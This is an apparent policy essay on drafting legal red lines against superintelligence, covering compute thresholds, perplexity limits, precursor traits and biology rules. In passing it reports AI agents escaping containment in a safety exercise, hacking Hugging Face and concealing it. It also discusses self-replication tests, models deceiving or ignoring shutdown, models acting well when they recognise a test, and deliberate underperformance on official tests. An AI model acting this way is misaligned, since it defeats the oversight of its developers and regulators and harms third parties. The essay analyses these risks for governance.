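None of the figures in kilograms or kilometres is a treaty ban. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets its inspection goals using a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The 25 kg figure counts only the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so it equals about 28 kg of metal at 90% enrichment and 125 kg at 20%. A country may legally own far more than these amounts under inspection, as Japan does with over 40 tonnes of plutonium, but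 taking even 1 kg for a weapon would break its agreement with the agency. In an earlier edition of the glossary that lists these figures, the IAEA (2001) warned that the document "has no legal status".

The missile figures have even less legal force. MTCR members call the arrangement an informal political understanding, with no binding obligations or verification system. Each government applies a strong presumption against exports above the line, but it can still approve them and can build such missiles for itself. The ban on tests is closer to what Hernandez describes, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, but the treaty has never entered into force.

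A treaty can define a red line by a number. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, and both destroyed their stocks. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a missile that broke the limit and Russia insisted that the missile's range was only 480 km.

Under nuclear law, states without nuclear weapons accept a broad ban on making them, and inspectors use the kilogram figures for nuclear material only to decide how closely to look. An AI treaty on this model would forbid superintelligence in general terms and use numerical thresholds to choose which data centres to inspect. A developer who stayed just under a threshold might avoid routine inspection but would still be bound by the ban.

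The thresholds inspectors use can also stay wrong for a long time. The U.S. Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that adopting the lower figure would require the IAEA, which is already short of money, to inspect about twice as often. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes a proposal to cut the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg.

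AI chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium in computing, but they are harder to define. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so it proposes measuring the total computing capacity of a cluster. Limits on training compute also become less effective as algorithms improve.

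### Conduct

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act forbids companies from selling or using AI for certain practices, including social scoring and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. An inspector can establish what a company did by examining its products, contracts and records. Lawmakers seem comfortable with banning particular uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that about half of these bans were in binding law, and that about half named a way to detect breaches. The international debate on red lines, by contrast, is mostly about capabilities.

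Hernandez objects that Article 5 lets a company develop a forbidden system internally, and that regulators can act only once the harm is measurable. Allowing internal development would defeat a ban on superintelligence, which could be dangerous before anyone sold it. The objection about measurable harm is overstated, since Article 5 bans the untargeted scraping of facial images for recognition databases whether or not anyone suffers such harm.

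Conduct rules can also target much earlier steps. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) guidelines absolutely prohibit only the export of factories for the most restricted missiles. Conduct rules may suit mirror life and solar geoengineering better than AI, because assembling a mirror cell or releasing particles into the stratosphere is a distinct physical act. But they cover only the acts their drafters thought of.

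### Purpose

A rule based on purpose can cover acts that nobody listed. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state breaks the rules if it removes nuclear material from peaceful activities to make explosives "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors do not have to prove a weapons plan if the state cannot explain where the material went. Since 2003, MTCR members have had to control exports of unlisted items that may be intended for missiles carrying weapons of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention also relies on purpose.

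Under a purpose rule, inspectors compare a site's records, equipment and stocks with its declared work, but governments can lie about that work, as the Soviet Union did for nearly two decades. The rule also does not address accidents. It would allow a company to build superintelligence to cure cancer, even if Miotti is right about the danger.

### How exact the line has to be

Several readers of Hernandez's post thought she was asking too much of campaigners. One pointed to the American ban on assault weapons, which had a simple name even though the law listed specific models, features and magazines holding more than ten rounds. On this view, a campaign can demand a ban on AGI and leave the definition to professional drafters. Hernandez did not object to simple slogans, but said that campaigners need a better answer when a legislator asks exactly what to prohibit.

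Another reader replied that the assault weapons law was precise about the wrong things. It was based partly on how military a gun looked, and it left more powerful hunting rifles legal. The same tension came up in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. A former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

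Some people would rather start with a ban that is too broad and narrow it later. One reader suggested treating every system as AGI unless its developer could show that it was incapable of being one. Another objected that a similar definition of a nuclear weapon would include a glass of tap water. A reader commenting on *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, the Substack version of the post, described a proposal to ban, among other things, any model expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 86.4% in March 2023, so that limit would have banned a product millions of people were already using. The reader admitted that the proposed limits might be too strict or too loose, but preferred to err on the side of caution.

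Another way to deal with loopholes is to leave some lines ambiguous. According to a lawyer working in Tokyo, Japan's tax authority does this deliberately and decides for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. It also publishes answers to companies' questions, but does not consider itself bound by them if someone exploits a gap in bad faith. An AI agency could work the same way, though Hernandez worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. An AI agency would also have to spot a loophole before anyone used it, whereas a tax authority can reopen old accounts and collect what it is owed.

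### Prison terms and vague laws

Giving an American agency that much discretion would raise a constitutional problem if a breach led to prison. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a criminal law must let ordinary people understand what it forbids, and must give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court considers the second requirement more important. The First Amendment Encyclopedia traces the doctrine to the Roman maxim that there is no crime without law, and the European Convention on Human Rights contains a similar principle.

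Courts accept looser wording in civil laws, such as those that impose only fines, because a mistake does less damage to the person who makes it. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, wants to abandon this framework, which comes from a 1982 case, but for now drafters have to work within it. For red lines, Hernandez wants penalties that companies cannot treat as a business cost. Prison is the obvious candidate, but it requires the clearest definition.

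When a defendant argues that a statute is vague, judges usually ask whether it was clear enough about what that defendant did, and they rarely strike down the whole statute. In one drug case, the law covered substances "substantially similar" to banned ones, and the court found it too vague to apply because scientists did not agree that the defendants' substance qualified. A prosecution over superintelligence could fail for the same reason. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for developing AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Unless the final text specifies the tasks, the pass mark and the people used for comparison, a prosecutor could argue that today's leading models already qualify, while the defence could argue that they fall far short.

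Listing specific items makes a red line clearer. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Supreme Court might have accepted a law requiring people to show police "credible and reliable" identification if it had listed the acceptable documents. Legislators can also require proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, which answers the complaint that the law gives too little warning. However, that requirement would give careless developers a defence, and it conflicts with proposals for offences that need no proof of intent.

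Legislators could split a red line into a civil rule and a criminal one. A regulator would use a broad civil standard to order a project to stop, and disobeying the order would be a crime that is easy to understand and prove. Secret projects would never receive an order, so failing to register a large project would also have to be a crime.

### Moving the line without a new treaty

Precise lines go out of date, so treaty drafters often put them in a technical annex that members can change without renegotiating the main text. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can make quick changes only for chemicals already listed, but the Chemical Weapons Convention also lets them add new ones. Its members added the Novichok nerve agents in November 2019, 20 months after an attack with one in Salisbury, England.

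Some procedures for updating definitions and lists are much weaker. The IAEA's board can add new materials to its definitions, but the change binds a state under a standard safeguards agreement only if that state accepts it. The IAEA considers neptunium-237 capable of sustaining a nuclear explosion, but the statutory definition omits it, so the agency monitors it under a separate scheme with the countries concerned. The 35 MTCR members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change to the annex.

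If an annex is easy to tighten, it is usually easy to loosen as well. Experts who worked on the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI told Hernandez that successive drafts grew weaker after comments from the companies expected to sign it. A treaty could guard against this by letting a majority tighten a limit but requiring unanimity to relax it. Speed would remain a problem for AI, because even a six-month procedure is slow when leading companies release several models a year.

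### The five methods compared

| Method | Real rule | What an inspector measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Serious potential risk" clause in the Armed Career Criminal Act | The probability of harm | Too vague to apply consistently; conclusive proof comes only after the harm |
| Capability | MTCR export limits at 500 kg and 300 km | Performance, from designs or tests | Makers design just below the line; the number ages; testing may require building the forbidden thing |
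| Input or precursor | IAEA accounting for plutonium and uranium | Quantities of material | The threshold may be too high; new methods may need less of the input |
| Conduct | Article 5 of the EU AI Act | What a company did, from its products and records | Too narrow; misses unlisted acts and, in this case, internal development |
| Purpose | IAEA ban on diverting nuclear material to weapons or unknown purposes | Whether stocks, equipment and records fit the declared use | Governments can lie; well-meant projects can still cause accidents |

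## Defining the line for AGI and superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 September 2026, combines several of these methods. It would ban superintelligence, which it defines by capability, and less advanced systems that show certain warning signs. It would also pause work on any system trained with more than a set amount of computing.

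The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Its wording still matters because other drafters may start from it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes Casar's plan for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at AI that builds better AI. When asked how that would work, Casar pointed to the September text. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

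### From "match or exceed" to "exceed"

The American definition became narrower in the three weeks between the announcement and the bill. The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September covered any system able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which included AGI as well as superintelligence. A press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders on the same day described systems that "surpass human intelligence". The bill set the higher threshold, requiring a system to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

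If a system equals a competent professional at all office work but is no better, the summary would have banned it as superintelligence, but the bill's definition would not. A system that far outperforms people at mathematics, programming and translation but fails at most other mental work might cover a "broad range" of tasks without covering "most" of them.

Under either wording, the verdict would depend on which people and tasks are used for comparison. The typical adult is a much lower bar than the best specialist in each field, and even how the tasks are listed can change the result. If a system wins on 55 of 100 tasks, including 15 in programming, and the drafters merge those 15 into a single task, the same system wins on 41 of 86, which is less than half.

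Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an older Senate bill, S.2938, in September 2025. According to Congress Docket's summary, its definition of superintelligence also includes long-term autonomous operation, in addition to superhuman cognitive performance. A system that only answers questions would seem to fall outside this definition, but a user can often turn one into an autonomous agent by connecting it to other software and letting it run. The Sanders and Casar summary covers such conversions by including systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities, so a court would have to decide which modifications count as easy.

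The bill's alternative test is whether a system could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This would cover a system that excels at only a few dangerous tasks. But no one could safely test for this ability, and whether a system has it depends on how well people can defend themselves, so better computer security could make a banned system legal.

### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

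OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. His remark is weak evidence about the model because he has an interest in promoting it, but under the definition in the summary, a prosecutor could have quoted it in court.

The remark would not be enough under the bill's definition, because OpenAI could concede that Astra matches people across most tasks and still deny that it exceeds them. The prosecution would have to show, task by task, that Astra outperforms a group of people that both sides accepted as the comparison.

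Astra would still have to satisfy the bill's other two rules. The pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, and every leading model of 2026 almost certainly used more. The separate ban on precursors may be the most sweeping part of the bill.

### The precursor list

The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of them, even for use inside a company. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

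This is roughly what Hernandez recommended, but current models already have several of the traits. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". In July, more than a thousand of OpenAI's own agents had already escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they were doing. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have, and that seems right given the bill's plain wording.

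Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, but a criterion as broad as "deceiving humans" would also cover systems that are not generally seen as steps toward disempowering humanity. Poker programs bluff, and Meta's Cicero, which played the board game Diplomacy at a strong human level in 2022, sometimes misled its opponents.

Any precursor rule is meant to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, though Reason also objects to the bill on this ground. The vagueness of "could lead to" is a more serious problem. If the six traits are only examples, judges would have to guess which other abilities might produce superintelligence, much as they once had to guess which crimes posed a "serious potential risk". If the list is complete, courts would still have to decide what words such as "greatly" mean.

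The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) also included deception among their red lines, but defined it more narrowly. Their version covers only a system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines, so a poker program would be allowed.

### Training compute in law

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. An inspector can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve, and the running time. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 7 × 10^25 operations. Legislators like this measure because it requires no judgement about intelligence.

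| Rule | Line | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk" and requires testing, security and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| S.2938 (proposed) | 10^26 | Developers must join a federal testing programme |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | 10^25 | Work pauses until a new federal regulator sets rules |

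Existing laws use the number to decide who has to do extra work, and a crude line is tolerable for that purpose. A European developer above the line can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line that does. Under S.2938, crossing the line also leads to an investigation. The bill's testing programme would help Congress determine whether systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control, according to the text on Congress.wiki. It would also draw up options for preventing this, including nationalisation.

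Using such a number to stop work altogether is a much bigger step. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023, and by June 2025 it had identified more than 30 models above 10^25. The pause would therefore cover successors to many ordinary products as well as attempts at superintelligence. A draft international agreement from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would set a lower ceiling of 10^24.

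### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a run of fixed size achieves what once required *g*^*t* times as many operations. For example, if efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^24 operations three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations today.

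The tripling figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly efficiency gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times.

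| Gain per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Operations that match an original 10^26 run after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.8 | 6 | 19 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3 | 27 | 243 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5.3 times | 5.3 | 149 | about 4,200 | 6.7 × 10^23 |

The American government first adopted the 10^26 line in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. At the middle rate, training has become about 30 times as efficient since then. A developer could now match the performance of a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations by using roughly 3 × 10^24, which is below every line in the laws and bills above.

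Progress has probably sped up since the study. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR's figure also reflects larger training runs, so it can't be used directly as a measure of efficiency gains. But if efficiency gains had doubled in pace, they would be ninefold a year, and a fixed line would be off by a factor of 729 after three years.

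There is also some evidence that low limits become outdated more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the largest efficiency gains depended on scale and that small models had improved far less than the usual estimates implied. A ceiling of 10^24 might therefore stay effective for longer than the table suggests.

Legislators can lower a line as it becomes outdated, but some have made this slow. S.2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. The European Commission can change its threshold unless the Parliament or member governments object. It would be safer for the line to fall automatically each year unless a regulator decided otherwise, because delay would then make the rule stricter.

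Even that would eventually stop working. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, can perform roughly 10^22 operations in a year of training. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run that now takes 10^26 operations would need only 10^22 in a little over eight years, and the regulator would then have to police individual chips.

Developers can also gain capability that the compute count does not measure, such as by training a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) or letting a finished model do more computing per answer. Crossing a compute line is therefore a good reason to examine a project closely, but it is a poor test of whether the resulting model is superintelligent.

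### Self-replication and automated research

The IDAIS statement is an attempt to describe the danger directly. Its first red line rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. The others cover deception, gaining undue power, helping people design weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious losses.

Pan and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* that two models, from Meta and Alibaba, made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. However, the researchers had given the models suitable software and access to their own files, and copying files is the easy part of self-replication.

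A few months later the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides replication into steps such as obtaining computing power, stealing the model's own files and staying in operation. The best models could rent computers and copy themselves out of poorly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. So models had crossed the red line by 2024 if replication only means making a copy, but had still not crossed it in 2025 if the copy must also keep running without help. A statute would need to specify which definition applies, and the second is closer to the actual fear, which is of software that people cannot shut down.

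Automated research is harder to define because it happens by degrees. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains why it might deserve its own red line. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, but developers could run enough copies of a capable system to add the equivalent of millions more. Those copies could help build better systems, and years of progress might take months. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

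Anthropic's use of AI would probably be legal under the IDAIS wording, since people approve and supervise the work. It would probably be illegal under the Sanders and Casar bill, where the only test is whether a system has the capacity. The IDAIS version is easier to comply with today but may become less effective even if its wording stays the same. A manager who approves thousands of experiments a day still gives explicit approval but hardly controls what the systems do.

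A legislator could instead set a numerical limit, such as forbidding AI from doing more than half of a company's research. But the share of work AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). METR's estimate implies a larger speedup, presumably because AI also helps people with the other 74%. A limit on speed would address the danger more directly, but to apply it a regulator would have to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Most of the evidence would come from the company, and Anthropic based its 26% figure on ratings by its own models.

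Some red lines concern what a system does. Violations of these are easier to judge, because investigators can examine logs and damage instead of arguing about the system's potential. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, it was clear without a theory of intelligence that the agents had broken into another company's computers. But violations can be judged only after they happen, and in this case OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

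The Future Society, which organises the Athens Roundtable on AI governance, would use reports of such incidents to refine red lines. For loss of control, regulators would have to rely on lesser incidents, such as an agent briefly ignoring a shutdown command.

### Limits based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit once it had shown adequate safeguards, much as under the Seoul pledges. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

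A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the pieces that really did come next. For a passage of *N* pieces with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, it is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*).

Suppose a model gives the four pieces of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01^(−1/4), or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity, and one that predicted every piece with certainty would score 1.

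Perplexity has advantages as a legal measure. A regulator can compute it on any text the model has not seen, without hiring experts to mark answers. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold misses. Ho and colleagues held text-prediction performance fixed when they measured those improvements.

Perplexity is a strange way to measure distance from human ability, however. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people did worse at this task than even fairly small models of the time. A regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from human performance about where to put the limit. Someone would have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which dangerous abilities, and then keep checking that the relationship still held.

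Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, such as fixing a program or winning a game. It can make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If the law limited only perplexity, a company could stop improving its model's text predictions and put all its effort into reinforcement learning. This might be worse for safety, because a model that learns to get rewards can also learn to get them by cheating.

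A developer could game the measure simply by changing how its model divides up text. If a model gives a passage a total probability of 1 in 10,000, its perplexity is 10 when it splits the passage into four pieces and 100 when it splits it into two. Regulators could prevent this by measuring per character. It would be harder to stop a developer from training a model to predict text badly during the official test while keeping its other skills. Perplexity might still work among companies that want to cooperate and share their data, but a criminal ban has to work against companies trying to evade it. For that purpose, Kaplan's objections look decisive unless regulators add other tests.

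### Which lines can be tested before training ends

A ban on superintelligence should ideally stop a project before the forbidden system exists. Developers save copies of a model during training, so inspectors can examine it before it is finished. How much they can learn from these copies depends on how the ban defines the line.

| Line | Before training starts | During training | Main weakness |
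|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the chips and schedule | Yes, as a running total | Ages quickly and misses distillation |
| Perplexity | Forecast from smaller models | Yes, on saved copies | Misses gains from reinforcement learning |
| Self-replication, hacking, help with weapons | No | Yes, on saved copies | Better tools may reveal the ability later |
| Automated AI research | No | Partly, on sample tasks | The real effect appears only in use |
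| Better than humans at most tasks | No | Roughly | No agreed tasks or comparison group |
| Able to disempower humanity | No | No | No safe test |
| Actual misconduct | No | Only if it happens then | The verdict follows the act |

Perplexity is easier to predict than most abilities. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) described an accurate forecast of the model's final performance at predicting text, which is directly related to perplexity. The forecast was based on runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4. The same report acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, and a red line concerns those abilities.

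Training compute is thus the only line that an inspector can apply with confidence before a project starts, but it is the weakest indicator of danger. Better tests require a partly trained system, which is acceptable for a model that may help someone hack a bank but riskier for one that might escape during the test or behave well because it recognises the test. The most workable arrangement is to use a low compute line to decide which projects must notify a regulator, then test saved copies for specific abilities, with a duty to stop if one appears.

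The legal limit has to be well below the level that legislators fear, because a model keeps improving between tests. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better methods. If a regulator used the same interval, a system that narrowly passed one test could have almost four times the effective compute by the next. The limit would need a margin at least that wide, plus an allowance for whatever the tests had missed. It would therefore forbid some systems that are probably harmless, and their developers would have good grounds to complain.

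## Defining the line for synthetic biology

An inspector could estimate an AI project's training compute before it starts, but biology has no equivalent single number. Drafters have therefore had to draw other kinds of line, none of which covers the whole field. Engineered microbes make most of the world's insulin, and related methods produce vaccines, food enzymes and pest-resistant crops. A general ban would kill patients who rely on those medicines. Even the American officials who in July 2026 cut off federal money for the riskiest experiments called life-science research necessary for health, agriculture and defence against biological threats.

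The rules that governments have adopted, or that somebody has seriously proposed, are much narrower. They forbid hostile purposes, control named pathogens, restrict experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, or rule out mirror life. Two American senators also want suppliers of synthetic DNA to check what they sell and to whom.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The treaty's first article, quoted in UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, forbids members to make, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion.

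The drafters left a list of banned agents out of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention so that it would keep up with science. It covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to organisms that nobody had imagined at the time. A state that built a mirror bacterium as a weapon would violate the treaty.

The ban is not absolute, as the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains. A hospital may keep botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, because doctors use tiny doses to treat muscle spasms. A vaccine laboratory may grow anthrax, though it would have difficulty justifying tons of it. "Protective" work can also look much like weapons work. In 2001 journalists revealed that the Pentagon planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine would stop it. Officials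 considered this legal because the purpose was defensive. An inspector could not have confirmed or refuted that purpose by examining the strain alone.

The treaty also covers weapons and equipment designed for hostile use of these agents, but members disagreed over who decides which items qualify. Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself. The United States objected that no member should decide this alone, and argued that the ban covered items whose design showed either that they could have no other use or that their makers intended them for hostile use. The ICRC points out that few items would meet this test.

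Like other purpose rules, the convention does not cover accidents. The Soviet Union broke its word, but even if every member complied, a drug company could cause a catastrophe by building a mirror bacterium to make medicines cheaply. Discussions at the think tank RAND produced the idea of banning mirror cells through the convention. The wording allows this, because members could declare that a mirror organism is a type of agent with no peaceful justification in any quantity. All members would have to agree, since the convention's review conferences work by consensus.

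### Lists of pathogens

Laboratories more often face rules based on lists. American law names several dozen viruses, bacteria and toxins as "select agents", and anyone working with them must register, secure the laboratory and let the government vet the staff. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among exporting countries, keeps similar lists for export controls. These are licensing rules, not prohibitions. Their great advantage is clarity, because a scientist knows whether the freezer contains Ebola and a prosecutor can prove it with a test.

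Lists go out of date because nature and laboratories both produce organisms that are not on them. SARS appeared in late 2002, but American regulators did not add the virus until 2012. Lists also identify organisms by name, but a biologist can change what a named organism does. In 2021 the regulators added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses, although they have never listed the ordinary COVID-19 virus. A mirror bacterium would be missing from every traditional list because it has no natural version to name.

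A pathogen list can become outdated overnight if a more dangerous organism emerges, whereas a compute threshold becomes outdated gradually. For that reason, US officials have moved away from using lists to decide which research to fund. Their 2012 policy on dual-use research covered 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the 2026 policy replaced it and its successors with a test based on the research's possible consequences. The select agent rules remain in force alongside the new policy.

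### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Virologists sometimes alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or infects new hosts, hoping to predict how it might evolve or to design vaccines in advance. Critics of this "gain-of-function" research fear that an altered pathogen will escape. The American government stopped funding some of this research in 2014, then allowed funding again in 2017, subject to case-by-case review.

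In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials wrote a permanent policy. The result was the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It denies federal money to research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

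1. making a biological agent more harmful, which expressly includes creating mirror organisms;
2. weakening the protection that immunity or vaccines give against it;
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

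The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, said in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that this ban was the first explicit prohibition of its kind. But an experiment falls under the ban only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote tells reviewers to weigh those consequences against any contribution to new medicines or vaccines. A strict red line would not allow benefits to be weighed against harms.

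The policy also has a category of "potential" dangerous research, which agencies can fund once an independent board is satisfied that it does not meet the full definition. Research belongs in this category if experts would expect one of the seven outcomes with "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but "highly unlikely" does not count. The policy gives no percentages, so one reviewer might consider a 1% chance non-trivial and another might call it highly unlikely.

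Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, believes it is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Both gave their views in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article that the Chinese news site Huxiu republished. The article gives some support to Gronvall's fear. About half of the 40 projects that officials halted in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat, and some antibody studies stopped too.

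Microbiologists worry most about losing research on vaccines and outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) would rather see the government spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit research needed "to detect, prevent, and treat illness". The government replies that the policy does not stop anyone from developing essential medical products, and that the review board can decide urgent cases within 30 days. But this reassures only scientists who can tell in advance whether the policy covers their work. Someone studying how tuberculosis becomes resistant to drugs may be doing exactly what the third outcome describes. ASM's complaint is persuasive against wording this broad, but would be less so against a ban limited to microbes that could start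 a pandemic, a restriction that the new policy dropped.

The ban is also enforced only through federal funding. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Universities that take federal life-science funds must report dangerous projects funded by others, but they do not have to stop them. The government only encourages companies without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping private research would require a new statute. Projects that design a dangerous organism purely on a computer remain eligible for funding unless they involve a country, institution or person on a government list of concern.

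Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until they have done so and the review board is working.

### Screening DNA orders

Controls on supplies could reach the private laboratories that a funding ban misses. Biologists often order DNA from specialist companies instead of making it themselves, so the seller can ask questions. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026, would have the Secretary of Commerce require these companies to screen both orders and customers, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). Devdiscourse's *Senators Push for New Regulations on Synthetic Gene Sales* (2026) names Amy Klobuchar as the other sponsor and says the bill provides for a list of potentially dangerous sequences.

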